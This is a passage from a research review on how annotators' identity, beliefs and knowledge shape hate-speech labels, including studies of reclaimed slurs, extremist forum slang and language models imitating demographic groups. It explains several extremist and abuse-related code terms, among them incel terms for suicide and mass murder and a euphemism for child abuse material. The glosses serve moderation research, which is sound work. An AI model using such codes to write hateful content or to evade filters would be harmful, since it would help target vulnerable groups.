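The control raters may have mistaken sarcasm about prejudice for prejudice itself and overlooked calmly worded hostility. The remark about the news story works much like a dog whistle, because its writer could claim to be complaining only about the reporting. But the researchers picked these comments from the 100 with the largest differences, so the examples don't show how often members notice such things.

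The raters also knew that their identity had determined their pool, which may have encouraged some to answer as representatives of their group. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate this effect from the effect of experience. Its control group discloses identity only after labelling. Annotators also rate how relevant their identity or experience felt to each post. The experiment uses only posts that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret differently, not just find more upsetting.

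Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored highest, at 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool and 0.71 for the African American pool. The order was reversed on a test set of news comments, where the African American pool's classifier scored 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. Neither test's creators had chosen annotators for their identity.

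### Attitudes and stereotypes

Identity may affect labeling partly because it is correlated with beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their views. Five of the posts expressed anti-Black prejudice without slurs or swearing; one was a question about why there was no white history month.

Black participants rated these five posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5. Racist beliefs, which the questionnaire measured as denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, were much more strongly associated with the ratings. Participants who held these beliefs more strongly found the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The gap between Black and white participants is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. Beliefs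 therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in participants' average ratings, and race for about 1%.

This comparison probably understates the importance of race. Some of the attitudes in the study correlate strongly with demographics, so race may affect labels partly through beliefs. Only 13% of the participants were Black. Both groups also found the posts fairly offensive, which left little room for the difference that might appear with subtler coded language.

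Participants with racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic. A team couldn't correct both errors by adjusting the threshold for calling a post toxic. Software can have a similar bias. On anti-Black posts, scores from the toxicity tool Perspective were closer to the ratings of participants with stronger racist beliefs.

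*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for sexist and misogynistic posts. Among 109 annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, political leaning and sexist attitudes affected how accurately people labelled posts and how readily they labelled a post as hate speech.

Annotators' stereotypes about the targeted group also matter. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues had 857 American adults label 56 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. Participants also rated a typical member of each group on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. For each extra point they gave a group for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hateful, and their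 odds of disagreeing with other annotators fell by about a quarter. Ratings of a group's warmth had no significant effect.

If this pattern holds more widely, annotators are more likely to overlook hatred of groups that they consider less capable. A majority vote won't correct a stereotype that most annotators share. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers measured perceived competence with one question about intelligence and chose posts because expert annotators had disagreed about them.

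These findings suggest that a project could screen annotators for hostile attitudes instead of recruiting by identity. That might reduce some biases, but it wouldn't give annotators knowledge they lack.

### Matching the person to the post

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, modelled each rating in four existing datasets of offensive and hateful language using characteristics of the annotator, features of the text, and combinations of the two. The model allowed for some annotators being harsher, and some posts being worse, than others. It also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only the clearer ones remained.

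In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Of the 22 effects that remained, 16 came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful or negative words. The other six came from combinations. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

These results don't rule out an effect of group membership. A woman might rate posts about football or taxes just as a man would, but read a slur against women differently. An average over all posts would mostly miss that difference, but an analysis that considers the annotator and the text together can capture it. In a third dataset, with annotators from many countries, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs related to prostitution.

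*From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) provides more direct evidence from one of the same datasets. It compares the majority label within a group with the majority label among everyone else. Membership in the targeted group made a difference, but in opposite directions for the two groups. Black annotators agreed with others more on comments targeting Black people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67) than on other comments (0.47), while women agreed with others less on comments targeting women (0.37) than on other comments (0.53).

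Attitudes also mattered in the analysis by Maurer and colleagues. In the international dataset, the only annotator characteristic with a consistent effect by itself was how much people cared about protecting others from harm. In the fourth dataset, the strongest predictors were whether annotators were fine with seeing a post and whether they thought it should be removed. Those answers are almost a second rating of the same post, so it is unsurprising that they predict the first.

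The first two datasets had only one effect in common, the number of negative words. When Maurer and colleagues split the international annotators into two similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method is also conservative enough to miss some real effects. An earlier analysis of one dataset had found demographic differences that theirs did not, possibly because Maurer and colleagues accounted for how harshly each annotator rated in general.

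A project therefore can't assume that a bias found in one dataset will appear in its own. Maurer and colleagues recommend assigning more annotators to the posts where they are likely to matter, for instance by asking many women from different backgrounds to label posts that contain slurs against women. Other posts may need fewer annotators.

### Giving outsiders definitions

If outsiders miss harm because they don't know the vocabulary, a project can explain the terms to them. *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani) used a structured database of terms to check existing labels. In a sample of 19,000 texts, about 3% mentioned terms for gender or sexuality groups that the annotators had not correctly identified.

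In a 2024 paper that appears on the Open University Knowledge Media Institute's *Paula Reyero Lobo* page, the three researchers and Miriam Fernandez then compared annotators from targeted groups with outsiders, before and after adding explanations of hate speech terms to the text. With the explanations, agreement between annotators rose by up to 11.3% on average, and the outsiders' labels moved closer to those of the group members.

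This is an easy way to share some of what members know, and it resembles the training that Chicago's formers gave to social-work students. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. If a note describes a term as hateful, outsiders may label every post containing it as hateful, including posts that quote or reclaim it. Notes also can't cover codes that the project hasn't discovered.

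Definitions also help less when people understand a word but disagree about how hateful it is. In *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024) collected judgements of words in example sentences and trained models to predict them. Including dictionary definitions improved the predictions overall, but not for words whose hateful connotations varied. For those words, information about the annotator mattered more.

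### Asking outsiders or language models to imagine being members

Another substitute is to ask outsiders how members would answer. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxicity ratings in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. On a limited budget, they got the best estimates of a group's opinion by using a few members' ratings to correct many outsiders' guesses. A project that uses this approach needs fewer members, but it still needs some.

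Language models could make such guesses far more cheaply. Piot and Parapar tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B). They told each model to adopt an identity, such as a woman or a Christian, and judge whether comments were hate speech. In another version, they asked the model to predict a different group's view, for instance by telling it that it was a man and asking what women would think.

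They then compared how much paired groups agreed with each other. The "human" column in the table gives Cohen's kappa between, for example, men and women. The other columns give the kappa between a model's versions of the same two groups.

| Groups | Human | Nemo, adopting identities | Llama, adopting identities | Llama, predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
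| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Nemo's simulated groups agreed with each other about as much as the real groups did, except on politics, while Qwen's agreed much less. But when Piot and Parapar compared Nemo's labels with those of real annotators from the other group in each pair, kappa was close to zero, so Nemo had reproduced the amount of agreement between groups but not their judgements.

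Llama did better when it predicted another group's view, with a kappa of 0.39 to 0.51 against the real group's majority. There is still little reason to prefer it to human outsiders. Its predictions of women's labels had a kappa of 0.44, while real men and women agreed at 0.65, although the two figures come from different sets of comments.

Llama also predicted more agreement between men and women, between Black and white people, and between Christians and atheists than the real groups showed. Piot and Parapar warn that high agreement may mean a model has understated real differences between groups, which are the reason for consulting them separately.

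All three models were small, and the prompts gave them little more than the name of a group. Today's leading models might imitate people better, and fuller descriptions of a person might also help. However, *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that models used only some of the demographic details they received.

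Any project that uses a model to imitate group members' labels needs labels from real members to check whether the imitation works. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that imitation often failed for the groups it was meant to represent. Its method treats the model's labels as a rough first estimate, corrects them with human labels, and collects more human labels from the groups that the model represents worst. This produces an estimate of a group's average rating, which can show whether a classifier is too lenient or too strict for that group but can't determine how to label an individual post.

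## How much do insiders disagree with one another?

A group's average rating can hide wide disagreement among its members. If a project hires three insiders to label a post and uses the majority's label, the result may depend on which three it hired.

Insiders disagree about reclaimed slurs, which are terms of abuse that members of the targeted group have taken up for their own use, often to express pride or friendship. The insiders in studies of these slurs therefore belong to the targeted group, and those who use the words themselves also belong to a community of speakers. But they have no code to protect, so their disagreements don't show how much white supremacists or drug sellers would agree about their own language.

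### Members of three groups label reclaimed slurs

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues had Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women label posts that contained the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. Each annotator chose one slur and labelled 100 posts. The questions included whether the slur was reclaimed, whether the use was derogatory and whom it was directed at. The last two were whether they would want moderation software to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

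Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures appear to be averages over all seven questions. No question scored above 0.33, while Suvarna and colleagues found 0.30 to 0.47 when they asked about toxicity.

Annotators agreed most on whether a slur was used in a derogatory way (0.19 to 0.33) and much less on whether it was reclaimed (0.05 to 0.18). They were unanimous about reclamation for only 3% to 7% of posts, and in almost all of those, everyone answered that the slur was not reclaimed.

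The table shows their answers to the two questions about reporting.

| Slur | Would report if author is a member | Would report if author is an outsider | Alpha, member author | Alpha, outsider author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Annotators would report far fewer posts when they supposed that the author was a member, but they still disagreed about which ones. Average alpha across the three slurs was 0.18 for member authors and 0.15 for outsiders. This small difference comes from the n-word. For the other two slurs, annotators agreed slightly less when they supposed that the author was a member.

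The researchers also trained a model to predict from the annotators' other answers whether they would report a post. The model relied most often on the supposed membership of the post's author, on whether the annotator found the use derogatory, and on whether the author aimed the slur at themselves. Membership was bound to be prominent because every post appeared twice in the data, and the two copies differed only in the author's supposed membership.

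A second analysis looked at what made annotators change their answer when the supposed author changed. For all three slurs, they changed it more often when they saw the slur as an expression of pride. For the n-word, they also changed it much more often when the post quoted someone. The paper describes these results as not statistically significant, but its table marks many of them as significant, so they are best treated as tentative.

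Interviews with seven of the annotators explain some of the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and felt like an outsider to it because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Another had known the b-word outside the United States as more openly misogynistic than it is among American women and queer people. Interviewees also thought that older speakers used the b-word mostly as an insult, while younger speakers were more likely to reclaim it.

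In this small study, 21 of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey finished the labelling. Chance and colleagues recruited participants through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI, and do not claim that the participants represent their communities. The paper's counts of how many people labelled each slur are inconsistent. One passage gives nine for the f-word and six for the b-word, but the numbers are reversed in the tables.

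With so few annotators, one person can change the result. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed fairly well on whether posts were stigmatising, scoring 0.62 on an agreement statistic called AC1. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two of them and the score fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the posts, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%.

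### How a toxicity tool scored the same posts

Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's "identity attack" score, which also runs from 0 to 1. On average, the two differed by 0.30 when the post's author was a member and by 0.22 when the author was an outsider. For posts with the n-word, the gap was 0.42 for members and 0.14 for outsiders. Perspective gave every n-word post a score of at least 0.40, which suggests that it would often flag Black users for using the word with each other. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the post used the short form of the f-word, which is British slang for a cigarette.

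The small gap for outsiders using the n-word is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If about half of the annotators would report almost any such post, a tool that scored every post 0.5 would match them closely without distinguishing one post from another. The comparison also assumes that an identity attack score measures the same thing as the share of people who would report a post.

### Agreement on what a word means

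People may agree more easily on what a word means than on whether a post does harm. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 examples of English queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 terms. One of the researchers labelled all the examples, and 33 volunteers of various genders and sexualities then checked a sample. Each volunteer judged, for 20 sentences, whether a given definition fitted the term, whether the sentence was harmful, and whether its author belonged to the group the term describes.

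The volunteers agreed with the researcher most on meaning (AC1 = 0.79), less on harm (0.66) and least on the author's identity (0.22). Sociologists who sorted extremist vocabulary for de Kock and colleagues agreed closely on whether a word was slang.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of statistic. Cohen's kappa for the first two questions was 0, because the researchers had already removed most wrong and harmful examples and nearly everyone gave the same answer. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when one label dominates. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 sentences as harmful but choose different sentences. They agree that the other 90 are harmless, so kappa is −0.05 while AC1 is 0.89. A project looking for rare harms should therefore also report how often its annotators agreed on the harmful items.

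The volunteers were also shown a definition, so the task did not test whether they would have recognised the term unaided, only whether they could confirm that "read" meant an insult in one sentence and reading a book in another.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Some disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency in each annotator's own judgments. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 native German speakers who were fluent in English judge whether 96 texts were hateful, then judge them again at least two weeks later. The researchers did not choose these annotators for belonging to a targeted group.

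Annotators gave the same answer across rounds 74.5% of the time (kappa = 0.49). The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their answers and the least consistent only 20%. With two possible answers, random guessing would give about 50%, so the annotator at 20% may have swapped the two answers in one of the rounds.

The researchers showed half of the texts in the other language the second time. They expected this to make labels less stable, because earlier work had found that swearwords feel weaker in a second language. But people repeated 76.9% of their answers when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. With 96 texts, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that switching languages caused much of the inconsistency.

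Two people agreed on 64.2% of the texts, so they disagreed on about 36%. People disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time. If these changes of mind were random, they would account for roughly 26 of the 36 percentage points, leaving about 10 for lasting differences between people. This estimate is rough because people who remembered their earlier answers would look more consistent than they were.

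Annotators learn from the work, so not all their changes of mind are random. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, to identify manipulation techniques in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. Agreement (alpha) was about 0.44 between a person's first and second labels and about 0.32 between different people. By the second round, the annotators worked faster and described the consequences of manipulation in more detail, and the experts' answers had become fuller than the others'. Some of the changed labels may therefore have been corrections.

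Relabelling can also make people seem to converge when they have not. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with the same annotator's earlier scores. But many of these texts were chosen because their first scores were far apart, and extreme gaps usually shrink on a second measurement even if nobody has learned anything.

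### Separating the causes

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, from sources such as inattention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. A team should correct the noise and keep the disagreement, but this is difficult because conflicting labels look the same in both cases.

Missing context clearly contributed to some of the disagreement in the reclaimed-slur study. Annotators saw only the text of each post. When one post said that women wanted "a lemonade moment so bad", one annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. But agreement remained low after specifying whether the author was a community member, so uncertainty about the author's identity can't fully explain the disagreement. Annotators still didn't know who the author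 was talking to, or in what tone.

The instructions also encouraged disagreement. Chance and colleagues gave people definitions but no training, and asked them to answer from their own experience rather than on behalf of their community. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive annotation, and they too found that it produced low agreement.

By contrast, in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) gave six transgender and non-binary annotators, also recruited through Queer in AI, an explicit definition of harm. Two people labelled each text. Kappa was 0.80 when the annotators assumed that the text's author belonged to the group the slur describes and 0.60 when they assumed that the author did not.

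The definition may have raised agreement, but it also settled in advance part of what annotators were asked to judge. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur as an insult, counted as harm only if the author was an outsider. Annotators who thought that members could also hurt each other with these words had few ways to record that view. The texts were also different, since Dorn and colleagues built them from tweets by non-binary people who seemed to be using slurs harmlessly.

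Carelessness is harder to assess in the reclaimed-slur study, which has no repeat labels. But insiders also disagree about norms when asked directly, with no post to misread. Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, asked 132 LGBT+ people who could legitimately use reclaimed slurs. Nine said only that nobody could, nine said that anyone could, and 16 said that only LGBT+ people could. The other 98 chose several groups, typically LGBT+ people and those close to them, and 19 of these also accepted such language in entertainment, art or literature. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Still, people with such different views would label many posts differently even if they read them carefully.

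A team could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It could show the surrounding conversation to a random half of its insiders. If they agreed with one another more than the rest did, missing context caused some of the disagreement. It could also give a random half a written rule and ask the others for their own opinion. Having everyone relabel some posts after at least two weeks would show how much each person's answers drift. Before any labeling, the team could ask each person who may use the word, then check whether the answers predicted the labels. Chance and colleagues' screening survey already included similar questions.

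### What a small panel's vote is worth

A small panel can easily misrepresent a divided community, even if every annotator is careful and has a firm opinion. Suppose that 60% of a community would report a post. A random panel of three has a majority for reporting it if all three would do so (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two would (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives a total probability of 0.648, or about 65%. Two independent panels of three would reach opposite decisions with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46%.

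| People on each panel | Chance that a panel votes to report | Chance that two panels contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

Small panels are much more reliable when most insiders agree. If 90% of the community would report a post, the majority votes of two three-person panels will differ only about 5% of the time.

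If each post in a collection had 60% support for reporting, alpha would be about 0, because knowing one person's answer to a post would not help predict another person's. The n-word posts with a supposed outsider as the author come close to this, with 54% of answers in favour of reporting and an alpha of −0.06. The majority label for such a post therefore depends mostly on who was on the panel.

### Comparing the remedies

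Larger panels make the result depend less on who happens to be chosen, but the improvement is slow. In the example, going from three people to five barely helps, and 25 people per post would be more than many communities could supply. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), which repeated whole rounds of labelling, found that a task with low agreement needed a very large number of labels to give stable results. In the German and English experiment, the majority verdict of all 22 people was steadier than the individuals' verdicts, but it still changed for about 12% of the texts.

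Extra insiders are most useful on posts where the first few disagree, so a project could start with three and add more only for those posts. This would miss some divided posts, because three people drawn at random from a community split 60 to 40 all agree 28% of the time.

Clearer rules are cheaper and can help more if the disagreement comes from confusion. When four of SLAyiNG's researchers tried out their guidelines on 25 examples, they agreed on 78% of the harm labels. After they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, agreement rose to 88% on harm and from 53% to 75% on the author's identity.

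A simpler labelling scheme can also produce agreement by removing distinctions that annotators wanted to make. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for hostility to autistic people, and they agreed most when choosing between two labels. In an earlier round, half of them had marked certain sentences as hostile to disabled people but not specifically to autistic people. When they later labelled as a group, they called all of those sentences anti-autistic. They may have settled the question by discussion, or some may have given way.

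When annotators really do disagree, a team can keep their differing labels. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because people disagree or because a text has more than one plausible reading. She argued that researchers should stop discarding these differences. A team can, for example, train a classifier to predict that 60% of annotators would call a post hateful, rather than simply that the post is hateful.

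This preserves minority views, but also mistakes. It doesn't solve the problem of small panels either. If four of six randomly chosen insiders would report a post, the share of the whole community who would report it could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

Removing careless annotators first is risky. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that filters for "spammers", people who rush or answer at random, distort the spread of labels. Conscientious annotators sometimes fail attention checks, and those with unusual but sincere views can appear to be guessing.

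Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built *NUTMEG*, a statistical model meant to separate real disagreement between subgroups from unreliable labeling. It assumes that each subgroup has one true label for each item. An annotator either gives that label or, with a probability that varies from person to person, "spams" by giving a label that doesn't depend on it. The model estimates each annotator's reliability and each subgroup's labels together, so it doesn't count a minority as unreliable just for disagreeing with the majority.

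On simulated data, a model that accounts for subgroups of annotators produced reliability estimates that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that ignored subgroups. The data had 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item.

Unlike the simulated annotators, however, the insiders in the reclaimed-slur study do not fit the model's assumption. If the model treated all gay annotators as one subgroup with one true answer, it would classify sincere dissenters as spammers. A team could group annotators by their views on who may use the word, but it would need enough annotators in each group.

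Other methods model each annotator separately. One kind trains a single network with a separate output for each person, so it learns both what they share and how they differ. A team can then see who would probably object to a new post and combine the predictions as it chooses. Ivey and colleagues point out that these methods can also learn people's mistakes. A model of six annotators from AI research networks predicts the opinions of those six people, which may not represent their communities' views well.

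### A moderator must still decide

One objection to keeping all the labels is that a moderator must still decide whether to remove a post when annotators split 60 to 40. Users also need to know what the rules allow, and a range of opinions on every hard case does not tell them. One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed, however, wondered whether removing a post to spare one person would harm others who used the word in good faith.

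A team can make a decision without pretending that everyone agreed. A platform might automatically remove a post if the model predicts that 90% of the targeted group would report it, and send a post at 60% to a person who can read the whole conversation. The threshold can depend on how much harm a mistake would do, which is why the Chicago researchers could let a single vote mark a tweet as aggressive. A team that has kept only majority labels can't make these distinctions, because posts that 60% and 90% of the group would report get the same label.

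This reply is persuasive, but the spread of opinion doesn't show where to set the threshold. Someone still has to decide how much weight a minority's objection deserves, and whose norms count when members disagree about who may use a word. Clear rules are still necessary for enforcement, and a record of the disagreement shows whose views a rule goes against.

Some platforms avoid part of the problem by letting each user choose what to see. That doesn't settle whether a post should be available at all, and the settings can be as crude as a word list. Chance and colleagues cite a user study in which a participant criticised an on-off switch for the n-word because it didn't account for African American users who reclaim the word.

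## Who can label extremist slang?

People who reclaim a slur can usually explain how they use it, even if they disagree with one another. Extremists have reasons to hide or excuse what their words mean, so projects turn instead to extremists' public messages to each other, scholars of extremism, members of targeted groups, and former extremists. Most of the quantitative evidence is about scholars and software.

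### Learning from adherents without hiring them

De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts, about half from an incel forum and half from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They wanted to know whether language models could recognise and explain the members' slang, which the researchers call a cryptolect. First they needed a list of possible slang words.

A program analysed who used which words. It placed users and words in one mathematical space, sorted the users into clusters, and ranked words by how close they lay to the centre of a cluster. The 3,050 top-ranked words from each forum became the candidates.

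This method draws on adherents' knowledge without their cooperation, and adherents have little reason to mislead readers when they write for each other. But the researchers left out words that 20 or fewer people had used, which would exclude the newest codes. They also left out characters other than letters, and so lost number codes such as 1488 and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

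Someone also has to check what a word means each time it appears. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026) compared 195 people who joined the incel community with 293,098 who did not, and tracked incel terms using other researchers' word list. The list includes "toilet", a derogatory term for a woman. If one in a thousand of the people who did not join mentioned an actual toilet, that would be about 293 people, more than the total who joined.

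### How scholars sorted the words

For each forum, one doctoral scholar in sociology sorted all 3,050 candidates, using ten example posts per word. The scholar could accept any word that suggested membership of the community: invented words such as "foid" (a woman), ordinary words with a new meaning, words borrowed from other groups, and the names of people important to the forum. Scholars were to include borderline cases, and their instructions listed "clavicles" as a valid word. A positive label therefore means that a word is typical of the group, whether or not it is harmful.

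The scholars accepted 1,401 of the incel words but only 399 of the Stormfront words. Incels coin more words, and 570 of theirs contained one of seven common fragments such as "-cel".

In a pilot, one of the researchers and the scholars labelled the same 50 words for each forum, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. That is good agreement, but a long list could still contain many errors. If about half of the pilot words were slang, a kappa of 0.76 means that two readers agreed on 88% of all the pilot words. At that rate, a second reader would have labelled roughly 370 words differently in a list of 3,050. De Kock and colleagues acknowledge that using one annotator per list is a limitation, and they warn that the scholars may know recent slang better than older slang.

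The instructions seem a poor fit for Stormfront because they repeat the examples from the incel version, including the incel slang "foids" and "mogging" (outdoing someone, usually in looks). The language models received the same instructions, so the mismatch may have made the Stormfront task harder for them too.

### How the models compared with the scholars

De Kock and colleagues gave the lists to seven open models, including versions of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.3 did best on both forums. The table shows its F1 scores, which penalize both wrongly accepted words and missed ones. The third row is a baseline calculated from the scholars' counts.

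| | Incel forum | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Words the scholars accepted | 1,401 of 3,050 | 399 of 3,050 |
| Best model's F1 | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| F1 from accepting every word | 63% | 23% |
| Correct definitions with ten example posts | 90.3% | 73.5% |

The model's higher score on the incel forum is less impressive than it looks, because accepting every word would already score 63%. Common fragments also made the incel words easier to spot. Without the 570 words containing these fragments, the best F1 fell to 71.0%.

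Giving models the scholars' full instructions instead of a short definition of in-group language raised the best F1 by about ten points. Example posts did not consistently help on this task. They led most models to label more words as in-group language, both correctly and incorrectly, perhaps because the prompt identified the forum the posts came from.

Examples helped far more when Llama 3.3 had to define a word. Experts judged 2,400 of its definitions. It correctly defined 44.7% of the incel words when it had neither the forum's name nor any example posts, and 90.3% when it had the name and ten posts. For Stormfront's words, the first post brought a large improvement and the next nine added little. The researchers think this is because Stormfront's members use more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't work out from the surrounding words.

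The choice of examples matters as well. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received were about helicopters. A person who knew the meme could have chosen better examples.

### A mistranslated post

One member of the incel forum wrote that "the movie is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". Llama 3.3 correctly translated "normies" as average people, but it took "roping" to mean forming romantic relationships, when on this forum it means suicide. It also misread "mentalcels" as isolated intellectuals. It translated "going ER" as experiencing extreme distress or rage, but members use the phrase to mean committing a mass murder of women, after the initials of the murderer Elliot Rodger.

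Each wrong guess fits the sentence, so a moderator who didn't know the slang would have little reason to doubt the translation. They would mistake a post about suicide and mass murder for the plot of a romantic drama. Even with a correct translation, they would still have to decide whether the writer was describing a film, making a joke or expressing a wish.

### What newer research finds

Newer models have replaced all seven and may do much better on these lists. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) studied cybercrime communities rather than extremist ones, but it suggests which kinds of code are still difficult. Models sometimes read altered spellings such as "m3th0d" correctly if they had enough context. They had more trouble with ordinary words that had a second meaning. One model took "cheese pizza video" to be about pizza, when the phrase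 was code for child sexual abuse material. Another error involved "djs", which meant the Australian department store David Jones.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested queer slang, and every model's definitions scored below the human benchmark. As with the incel words, models did better when given the type of slang or a sentence containing the word.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on three reclaimed slurs. None reliably matched community members' labels, and the moderation systems had no clear advantage. It concludes that definitions in a prompt can't replace judgement about context. But when Chance and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, community members barely agreed with each other, so some of the mismatch may be due to the labels. Both studies concern communities that extremists often target, and neither shows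 how well current models understand extremists' own codes.

The models may struggle partly because developers often remove toxic text from training data. De Kock and colleagues point out that this makes models less likely to produce hateful language but may also make them worse at understanding it. Some extremist text still remains. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found about one extremist document per 2,000 in a sample of training data, and treats this as a minimum.

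### Three people label the same extremist posts

*Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) shows that labels can depend heavily on which outsider assigns them. Its dataset, COUNTER, contains about 7,800 posts, mostly far-right ones in English and French and jihadist ones in Arabic. A contractor followed fixed rules to rate each post on a six-level scale for radicalisation and a five-level scale for how strongly it called for action. Two linguists then labelled the French posts and 921 of the English ones. The researchers kept the linguists' initial instructions loose to see differences in judgement.

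The first linguist was a practising Muslim of North African background, and the second was a left-wing Catholic of European background. The team chose them for their experience and language skills, not as insiders. The study had only one person from each background, so it can't show how much background mattered.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Pair | French, radicalisation | French, call for action | English, radicalisation | English, call for action |
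|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| First linguist and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Second linguist and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The second linguist agreed more with the contractor than with the first linguist on French calls for action, even though the two linguists had the same instructions. Every pair of annotators agreed less in English than in French. Both linguists were native French speakers and found the English posts cruder and more violent than the French ones. Riabi and colleagues say that annotators need near-native knowledge to recognise puns such as "Klan Chowder".

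The linguists also labelled 300 posts that a language model had written in the style of extremists. They agreed more than on real posts in English, with kappas of 0.51 for radicalisation and 0.40 for calls for action, but about the same in French. They noticed that the model sometimes relied heavily on stereotypical keywords, which may have made its English posts easier to judge. A team that tests its guidelines on invented posts may therefore overestimate how much its annotators will agree on real ones.

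Riabi and colleagues kept all three annotators' labels and tested different ways of combining them. A French classifier trained on the contractor's labels scored 65.7% on calls for action when tested against the contractor's labels, but 52.6% against the majority vote of all three annotators. Another version, which learned to predict each annotator's labels separately and then took a vote, scored 58.3% against the contractor's labels and 57.0% against the majority vote.

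Changing the answer key thus moved the score by 13 points. By comparison, when de Kock and colleagues further trained a classifier on millions of forum posts, its score for English calls for action rose from 64.6% to at most 69.0%. The extra training may mainly have taught the classifier how people write on forums rather than extremist codes. Incel posts alone raised the score to 68.1%, but Stormfront posts alone did not raise it, even though the English part of COUNTER is mostly far-right. Stormfront posts helped only when the classifier also learned a second task, such as predicting a post's ideology.

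The linguists' work, which included replacing personal details in the posts, took 12 person-months and cost €72,000 before supervision and overheads. This expense helps explain why other teams use only one annotator.

### Jewish volunteers and the Online Hate Index

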